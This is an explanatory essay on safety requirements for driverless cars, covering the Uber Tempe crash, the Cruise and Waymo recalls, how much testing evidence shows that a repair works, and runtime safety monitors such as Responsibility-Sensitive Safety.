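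A machine learning engineer at Cruise said that a new version could get worse at something only if it also made an improvement that might matter more. This is a sensible way to develop software, but someone has to decide which losses are acceptable. If the requirements don't specify which abilities are safety-critical, an engineer might accept a version that detects fewer cyclists because its average performance is better.

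The interviews are useful evidence that these problems occur, but they can't show how common or harmful they are. Saeeda and Abraham chose participants, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for their expertise, and did not measure how many requirements were out of date. Many of the comments they quote describe rapidly changing technology and don't mention neglected documents, so the link between the two depends largely on their interpretation of the transcripts.

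### The missing requirement in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

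Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their movement to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, and it discarded the record of her past positions each time it changed her classification.

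| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

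The car then waited another second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software also capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly braking could increase. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

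These requirements affected how hard the car hit her, even though they look like performance requirements for a smooth ride with few false alarms. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at almost 70 km/h. If it had started braking immediately under the same limits, it would have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. Uber later let the braking build up four times as quickly, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

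People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its human operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the operators for this hazard, but had not written a matching requirement for the software.

The Uber crash is weak evidence that such requirements are inherently hard to find, because an ordinary hazard analysis would probably have included pedestrians crossing between junctions. Uber had no formal safety plan and no corporate safety division. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

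After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation can't show whether the missing requirement would have been enough by itself. The original car could have followed a rule about pedestrians and still hit the woman, because its software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

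## Does finding and repairing interactions one by one work for driverless fleets?

Finding and repairing interactions one by one works only partly for driverless fleets. A company can correct thousands of cars within days, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses after one repair and kept driving into closed freeway lanes after two others. Even when the incidents stop, a company may need years of driving to show that a rare fault is gone.

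In the three cases below, engineers had given the car a sensible aim, such as staying out of the way of traffic. The software pursued that aim when the car should have stopped or stayed in its lane.

### A pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

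Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others. The software mistook this collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over. Pulling over keeps a stopped car from blocking traffic, as robotaxis had done on a San Francisco street the year before. But it was safe only if the software had judged the collision correctly and nobody was under the car.

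Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. (In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which can be a software update.) Cruise estimated in its recall report that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

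Nobody learned how well the repair worked on the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company never resumed driverless rides for the public. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### School buses and a new prediction method

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers generally have to stop and wait. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped and then drove on too early.

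Waymo's software had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus was still displaying its signals.

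The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the change to the predictions applied to road users in general. The hazard arose from the combination of the two, so it is a good example of an emergent interaction.

Waymo repaired the fault quickly. The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the path over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

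After media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It declined to suspend service and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

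Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by the middle of January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

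The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but its preliminary account suggests that this car passed the bus for a different reason. The software stopped for the bus, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The November repair dealt with one cause of the hazard. Engineers would have needed to look for others, such as mistakes by the people who help the car when its software is unsure. An STPA team would do this in its last step, by listing every scenario in which the car might drive past a stopped bus.

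### Did the school-bus repair fail?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars, to assess whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had "received no citations since March". NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

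Both statements can be true, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March. The repair may still have helped even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the following seven months of school. Most incidents would have happened after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 3.6. To tell how much the repair helped, NHTSA would need the monthly figures and preferably the number of buses the cars met.

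Waymo's statement is fairly strong evidence of a later improvement. The 12 citations came within about 50 days in the autumn of 2025. Schools were open for roughly 140 days between the start of April 2026 and early November, so the old pace would have produced about 34 citations. There were none, which suggests that the rate fell by at least 90 per cent. This estimate assumes that the cars met buses as often as before, and that cameras recorded violations and police acted on them as reliably. It also doesn't show whether the November repair or a later change caused the drop.

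### Freeway construction zones

The record is worse for closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the first incidents and the remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later dates come from news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures. |
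| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and resumes freeway driving on 25 June. |
| Around 1 August | The cars return to Bay Area freeways. |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents occur. |
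| 11 November | California bans the cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for closed lanes, with no finished remedy. |

Waymo gave two causes for the May incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might detect something in its lane and steer into the gap between two cones because the closed lane looks empty. (This example is hypothetical, because Waymo did not name the hazards in its report.)

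An engineer who separately tests two safety aims, avoiding obstacles and staying out of construction zones, may find that the car does well on both, because the conflict appears only when the car can't satisfy them together. Fixing that conflict can also create a new problem. If the software always gave priority to staying out of the construction zone, a car might stay in its lane and hit a stopped lorry even though the closed lane was empty. Engineers therefore have to decide which danger is worse in each situation, and the answer depends on how confident the software is about each one.

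The June remedy made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and changed the priorities. The updated cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone. Waymo made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had already entered one. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars returned to Bay Area freeways about five weeks after returning to freeways elsewhere.

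On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents".

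The new recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

The June repair had not controlled the hazard. The later incidents may have had different causes, but a construction worker is in the same danger whatever the cause. The repair may still have helped the cars avoid many closed lanes that they would have entered before.

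Waymo filed another recall on the same day. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company describes a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

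### How many clean encounters show that a repair works?

California wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones. Engineers can define "reliably" as a maximum failure rate, but the evidence they need grows quickly as that rate falls.

Suppose a repaired car still drives past a stopped bus in a fraction r of its encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n in a row without a violation is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ʳⁿ for small r. The team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r if it sees no violations in enough encounters to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that takes about 3/r encounters.

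| What the team wants to show | What it needs without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 bus encounters | 3,000 encounters |
| Fewer than 1 collision like the Cruise one in 10 million miles | 30 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Showing that the failure rate is below r takes 3/r encounters if no failures occur, about 4.7/r if one occurs, and about 6.3/r if two occur. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the number of encounters needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

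The last row of the table is far out of reach for road testing. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 15 hours a day, the fleet would cover about 25 million hours a year and need around 120 years to reach the total in that row. Koopman and Wagner made a similar argument in 2016 against relying on test driving alone. Targets this strict occur in practice. In the BMW example from an earlier section, the team allowed one death per billion hours from a single traffic situation.

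A smaller test can rule out only higher violation rates. In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park to test its software. According to Ekbatani, Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. If each car had met a bus every two minutes without a violation, the 240 encounters would have shown only that the violation rate was below 1 in 80. The district recorded two or three more violations after the test.

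Even the 3/r rule usually underestimates how many encounters are needed, because an encounter counts only if the old fault could have appeared in it. A car that stops because the traffic ahead has stopped, for example, would pass the test with or without the repair. If the software calculates that the car is in the way in only one of every 20 bus encounters, 3,000 encounters provide only 150 tests of the November repair.

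The encounters also have to be independent. On 18 May, seven cars with the same software entered construction lanes. If they all met the same layout of cones, the seven entries count as one mistake. Likewise, 100 cars that drive correctly past one construction site provide little more evidence than the first car did, because other sites may look different.

Engineers can reduce the amount of driving by testing parts separately. In the BMW example, the car's limit is one failure in 2 million encounters. Showing directly that it meets this limit would take 6 million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of ordinary driving at one encounter every 50 hours. Showing that each of the three sensors misses fewer than one obstacle in 2,450 takes only about 7,350 encounters. But the shorter test would probably not reveal a shared cause that disabled all three sensors once in 100,000 encounters,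 even though that would make the car fail 20 times as often as its limit allows.

Teams also create the situation on purpose, on a test track or in a simulator, which can replace years of waiting for rare events. These tests provide good evidence about the situations the team has thought of, but in August 2025 the team would have had to think of a car whose software classifies it as being in the way of a school bus.

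### When the software changes before the count is complete

Robotaxi companies keep changing their software, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Suppose a fleet meets 200 stopped school buses each school day, so it needs 15 school days to collect 3,000 encounters. If the company releases new software every 10 school days, no version reaches 3,000.

The company could add up the encounters from several versions if it could show that the changes didn't affect how the cars respond to buses. Engineers can often show this for conventional software with a change-impact analysis. It is much harder for a neural network, because retraining adjusts many of its internal numbers together. A team that retrains a network to recognise scooters better can't simply trace the change to show that the response to school buses is unaffected, so it has to test that response again.

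The August 2025 release is a warning about this, although Waymo did not say in its recall report whether the new prediction method was a trained network. The engineers improved one general ability and unintentionally changed what the car did at school buses.

Companies usually respond with regression tests. They collect thousands of past situations and run each new software version through them in simulation to catch any old fault that returns. These tests are valuable and easy to repeat, but the recorded road users do what they did on the day, even if the new software makes the car behave differently. If the simulated car now brakes earlier, the recorded cyclist behind it may ride through it. Engineers can replace the recorded cyclist with a simulated one, but then they have to show that the simulated cyclist behaves like a real one.

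A simple model shows how continual change can keep the repair cycle from eliminating harmful interactions. Suppose each release adds two new harmful interactions on average, and the company finds and removes half of all the remaining ones before the next release. The number left after each round settles at two. If the company removes only a fifth each time, the number settles at eight. The formula is m(1 − f)/f, where m is the average number of new interactions per release and f is the share the company removes.

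The first section's calculation assumed a finished design, for which the repair cycle eventually ended as long as each repair created less than one new problem on average. If a fleet's software keeps changing, the company can reduce the number of hidden interactions by finding them faster or by making changes that create fewer of them, but in this model it never removes them all.

### Tests that give a different result the next time

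An engineer would naturally check a repair by recreating the situation in which the car failed and seeing whether it now does the right thing. This works well if the software always responds the same way to the same situation, but driving software often doesn't, because small differences in sensor noise or in the timing of parallel calculations can change its decision.

Suppose the unrepaired car fails in a certain situation 10 per cent of the time. If the engineer repeats the situation once after the repair, the car has a 90 per cent chance of passing even if the repair did nothing. The engineer needs 29 passes in a row before the chance that a car with an ineffective repair would pass them all falls below 5 per cent.

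Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a deeper problem. A team can run only a tiny fraction of all possible tests, so each test has to stand for many similar situations. Li and colleagues argue that most test methods rely on two assumptions about the driving software:

- **Rationality:** software that passes a difficult test also passes easier ones. If the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, it should also stop when the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead.
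- **Determinacy:** software that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point can also complete it from any point along the way. If the car begins to brake for a red light 60 metres away and stops correctly, it should also stop correctly when the test starts 40 metres away at the speed it had there.

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs, most of which did not meet both assumptions. When such a program passes a test, the result shows little about neighbouring situations, so testing the hardest distance doesn't cover the rest of the range. They conclude that nobody can currently obtain strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of driving software, and they recommend designing it to be rational and determinate from the start.

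The conclusion may not hold for commercial fleets, whose developers have far more data and engineers than most open projects. Li and colleagues did not test Waymo's software. But they studied only favourable conditions, in which the car has no faults, everyone else obeys the traffic rules and the roads have no temporary construction sites. Waymo's repeated freeway incidents happened in conditions the study excluded.

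They also warn that the software can pass some tests by luck. If a car approaches a green light at a speed that lets it pass without slowing, the test can't distinguish careful from reckless driving. The same applies if a repaired car meets a school bus just as the bus driver retracts the stop arm.

### The fleet's crash record

The best evidence for the repair cycle is Waymo's overall record. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also reports a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter.

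Waymo divides the number of crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever caused them, by the miles its cars have driven without a person behind the wheel. It compares this rate with an estimate for human drivers based on police records in the areas where it operates. It raises that estimate because people don't report every crash to the police, and adjusts it because robotaxis spend more of their time on busy streets than the average car does.

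Outsiders can check part of this because companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA. The human crash rate is easier to dispute because Waymo chooses how to adjust the police records. Koopman's objection to comparing a new robotaxi with drunk drivers and people in old cars also applies here.

These choices can't easily explain the whole difference, because the human rate would have to be about 5.6 times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Excluding drunk drivers would probably change the human rate much less than that. If it lowered the rate for injury crashes by 28 per cent, as it did for deaths in the earlier calculation, Waymo's cars would still have 75 per cent fewer injury crashes.

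The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. By the 3/r rule, even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would barely have shown that its rate was below the average. The average includes rural roads and freeways, so it is only a rough guide to city driving.

The record mostly covers city streets. Waymo didn't open freeways to public riders until November 2025, so freeway trips can make up only a small part of the total. A good average in cities is weak evidence of how the cars handle construction zones at freeway speeds.

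### How a good average can hide a failed repair

A fleet can avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a repair that doesn't work. Many human crashes involve distraction, alcohol, tiredness or speeding, and software that monitors the road constantly and obeys the speed limit can prevent a large share of them. The incidents at school buses and construction zones came from mistakes that attentive human drivers seldom make in the same way, and such incidents are rare compared with ordinary driving.

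Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance the fleet drove, and the fleet had 180. If a failed repair caused 10 more, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 81 per cent. Nobody could detect the failed repair from this average, even if all 10 crashes involved children at bus stops.

The known incidents affect the average even less, because Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or from the recent closed-lane incidents. Crash statistics include a hazard only after it has hurt someone. According to Claims Journal, a car in Austin stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The student was unharmed, so the incident doesn't count as an injury crash.

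Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In the NTSB's account of 12 January, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. Ekbatani reports that cameras on all 519 of Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. If half of those happened by the middle of January, Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.7 per cent of the total. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver if they made up more than 0.7 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but the violation counts alone don't show whether they did.

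The repair would be worth insisting on even if the cars did better than average, because a software fault may recur in every car running the same version when it meets the same situation, and one company can correct them all. Human drivers make different mistakes for different reasons, so ticketing one driver does little about the others.

### What fast updates add

Waymo owns its cars, so it can repair them without persuading thousands of owners to visit a workshop. It installed the school-bus repair in 12 days. A company can also compare recordings from its whole fleet, so a mistake by one car in Phoenix can lead to a correction for cars in San Francisco.

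The company can withdraw a function even faster than it can repair one. Waymo shrank its operational design domain by restricting freeway driving in April, May and November 2026, and Rivers compares the latest restriction to Waymo's response to a fault on flooded roads. This is the easiest kind of fix to check, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. It is harder to decide later whether there is enough evidence to let the cars return.

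Fast updates also spread new faults. The change that caused the school-bus incidents reached the fleet through a software update, as did the repair. Companies can limit this danger by installing new software on a few cars first, but a small trial reveals only frequent faults. Suppose a company tries a release on 150 cars that together meet 10 stopped school buses a day. If the software wrongly passes one bus in 1,000, the first violation would be expected after about 100 school days. Waymo released its new software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The first known violation came on 22 September.

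The speed also changes the regulator's role. Waymo finished the school-bus repair on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall report on 10 December, so NHTSA could review the repair only after the cars were using it. There was a strong reason to install the update first, since waiting would have left a known fault in the cars for longer. But the first independent check of the repair then came from cameras on school buses, and from the drivers and children around them.

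Airlines also learn from incidents across a fleet, but an airliner's design may stay nearly the same for years, so evidence from each flight still applies to later ones. Robotaxi companies can correct a known fault much sooner, but they have less time to learn about each version before they replace it.

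## Can safety requirements be kept separate from the driving function?

Engineers can keep safety requirements separate from the driving function when a few measurements are enough to detect the danger, as when one car follows another too closely. This is much harder when detecting the danger requires recognising what lies ahead, such as a closed lane or a flooded road. A company can also bar its vehicles from driving in conditions it can't write requirements for, but then it needs a reliable way to tell when those conditions begin.

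### A second list of requirements

Koopman and Wagner proposed leaving the functional requirements unmarked and writing a second list only for safety. Each item is an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times, however the car performs its task. "The wheels must not lock" is an invariant for the parking brake. A driverless car's list might include a top speed for each road and a minimum distance to the car ahead. Together, the invariants form a safety envelope.

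The separation has some support in theory. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, recount that in 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider showed in 1987 that any required behaviour can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. A car that stays parked satisfies most envelopes, so the driving function has to supply the liveness part.

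Preventing harm sometimes requires a vehicle to move. A car on a level crossing has to get off before the train comes. Engineers can write this as an invariant, such as "never stay on the crossing for more than five seconds", but they can't enforce it by stopping the car.

Koopman had worked on the idea years earlier. Black and Koopman (2008), in *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies*, proposed a method for breaking a system's safety goal into subgoals for its parts. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, applied the method to a semi-autonomous vehicle and monitored the goals and subgoals while it ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system goals but missed others, so the subgoals didn't fully cover the original goals. Monitoring at both levels also exposed errors that a human tester might not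 have noticed. This is a good reason to check the envelope for the whole car as well as for each part.

A separate envelope would also help with constant software updates. If the company retrains the driving software but does not change the monitor, its evidence about the monitor remains valid. The company still has to measure how often the monitor intervenes with the new software.

### What happens after the monitor says no

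To enforce the envelope, engineers can use a monitor/actuator pair. In a driverless car, it might work like this:

1. Ten times a second, the driving software proposes a path and speed for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor uses its own measurements to calculate whether the car would stay inside the envelope.
3. If so, the monitor passes the command on to the brakes, motor and steering.
4. If not, or if no command arrives in time, the monitor disconnects the driving software.
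5. A simpler fallback controller takes over and brings the car to a safe stop.

Under ASIL decomposition, the driving software can stay at QM if a sufficiently independent monitor takes on the full ASIL D requirement, so the company doesn't have to apply ASIL D methods to a neural network. The driving software must still make few mistakes, because each one triggers an emergency manoeuvre.

Shutting down is enough to make some machines safe. *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges* notes that it works well for lifts and trains, and that a stalled engine in a car is safe much of the time. In those cars, though, a driver can still steer to the side. A driverless car travelling at 108 km/h and pointing one degree off the direction of its lane drifts 0.9 metres sideways in 1.7 seconds, which is enough to leave a typical lane.

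Gleirscher and Kugele call a design fail-silent if it excludes the failed part, and fail-operational if it keeps the original function going. A monitor/actuator pair is fail-silent, but a moving car still has to steer and brake, so the pair needs a fallback controller.

The fallback can be simpler than the main software because it doesn't have to find a route, overtake or finish the trip. It also only has to work briefly. Suppose the monitor disconnects the driving software once every 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails once every 10,000 hours and needs one minute to stop the car. The fallback then has about a 1.7 in a million chance of failing during that minute, so both fail together about 1.7 times per billion hours. As with other redundant parts, this estimate holds only if the fallback was working when the minute began and the two share no cause of failure. Nothing backs up the fallback,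 so engineers must develop it to the strict level too.

### One envelope in full

The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes an accident and can cope with reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They don't try to rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it. Their five rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents where possible.

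The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The rear car must leave enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

where

- v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
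- a is the most it may accelerate during that time
- b is the least it will brake afterwards
- B is the most the front car will brake

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres while it responds and 96.1 metres while it brakes, and the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The minimum distance is 15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres.

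When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must react within the response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is enough to avoid a collision. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and when it first does, it is still just long enough for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* gives formal proofs for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two approaching each other in one lane.

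The proof holds only if the assumptions do, and the required distance depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Minimum distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| As above | 55 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 66 m |
| The rear car needs 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 77 m |
| The rear car can count on only 4 m/s², for example on a wet road | 79 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 111 m |

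If the rear car keeps a gap of 55 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 38 km/h while fully obeying the rule. The last row is more plausible than it looks, because a car that crashes into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it.

The safest assumption about other drivers would make driving impractical because cars would have to leave much longer gaps. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,800 cars per hour at a gap of 55 metres but only about 930 at 111 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values a car may assume for other drivers' behaviour, though this wouldn't make those drivers behave accordingly.

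RSS also shows how engineers can keep safety rules from contradicting each other. Each car ahead puts an upper limit on acceleration, so a car that obeys the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. RSS avoids this by making the rear car responsible. The Cruise pull-over and the closed freeway lanes had no such solution, because either staying put or moving could be dangerous.

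### What the monitor has to detect

The formula for following distance is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Goodloe notes in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that a run-time check can protect a system only if the check itself can be trusted.

In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby suggests that a very simple monitor might contain no errors. The paper estimates the chance that the main software and the monitor both fail by multiplying the chance that the main software fails by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If the driving software makes a dangerous mistake in one encounter in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error, both fail in at most about one encounter in 10 million. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect monitor never works.

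Even a monitor without programming errors will approve a dangerous command if its sensor data wrongly shows an empty road. Its measurements of distance and speed may come from a neural network, which brings back the specification problems that the separate list of safety requirements was meant to avoid. If the monitor and the driving software use the same network, both will miss any pedestrian that the network misses.

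Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. They say this could support a target of one fatality per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. The arithmetic is plausible if the subsystems are independent. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/r rule, confirming that error rate takes about 95,000 error-free hours for each subsystem. As with BMW's three sensors, the result would not hold if even a small share of the errors had a common cause.

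Engineers can simplify the monitor's task by having it detect whether something is in the way, without identifying it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software misclassified the woman but placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. A monitor that took half a second to respond and braked at 7 m/s² for any object in the lane would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 40 km/h. It wouldn't have prevented the crash, because that required predicting her path while she was still in the next lane.

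### False alarms and the cost of caution

A monitor that brakes for every object also brakes for steam and plastic bags. Suppose it performs ten checks a second and wrongly triggers braking once in a million checks. Each car then makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 4,488 cars that each drive 15 hours a day, that makes about 2,400 stops a day, any of which could cause a rear-end collision.

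The monitor could act only after flagging a problem three times in a row, which would filter out most isolated errors. Uber's one-second delay served the same purpose. But waiting for three flags adds 0.2 seconds to the response time, which increases the minimum distance in the RSS example from 55 to 64 metres.

Even a correct intervention can be unpleasant. If a car merges 30 metres ahead at 108 km/h, the rule in the example requires braking at 5 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (2022)* calls such responses potentially "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel efficiency. The driving software therefore has to leave more room than the envelope requires, so that the monitor rarely intervenes. The safety requirements still shape the design of the driving function, even though they are listed separately.

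Koopman and Wagner describe an unmanned military vehicle, the APD, that used a safety monitor in about 2009. Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle*, ran a monitor on recorded test data and detected violations of several safety requirements. Finding violations in a recording is easier than protecting a moving car, because a false alarm in a recording takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time, while one on the road could stop the car on a motorway.

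### A place small enough to specify

Engineers can also narrow the operational design domain until they can write the requirements. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) does this for delivery vans that drive themselves between the washing, charging and loading stations of a depot. Sensors around the depot track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. Each van also has its own short-range obstacle detection and emergency brake.

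Pandey and colleagues applied four guide words to the functions and found eight hazardous events, all collisions with pedestrians. The causes include lost braking, unintended acceleration, a broken or delayed radio link, failed sensors in the depot, wrong predictions and an emergency stop that doesn't work. They derived six safety goals and rated them for three situations. "Slow" means below 10 mph (16 km/h), and "fast" means 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h).

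| Safety goal | Assigned to | Slow, access restricted | Fast, access restricted | Fast, people anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect obstacles within stopping distance and avoid them | Van | QM | QM | B |
| Stop fully and immediately, even after a single failure | Van | QM | QM | B |
| Limit speed and acceleration | Van | A | A | C |
| Keep the radio link robust and monitor it | Both | QM | QM | A |
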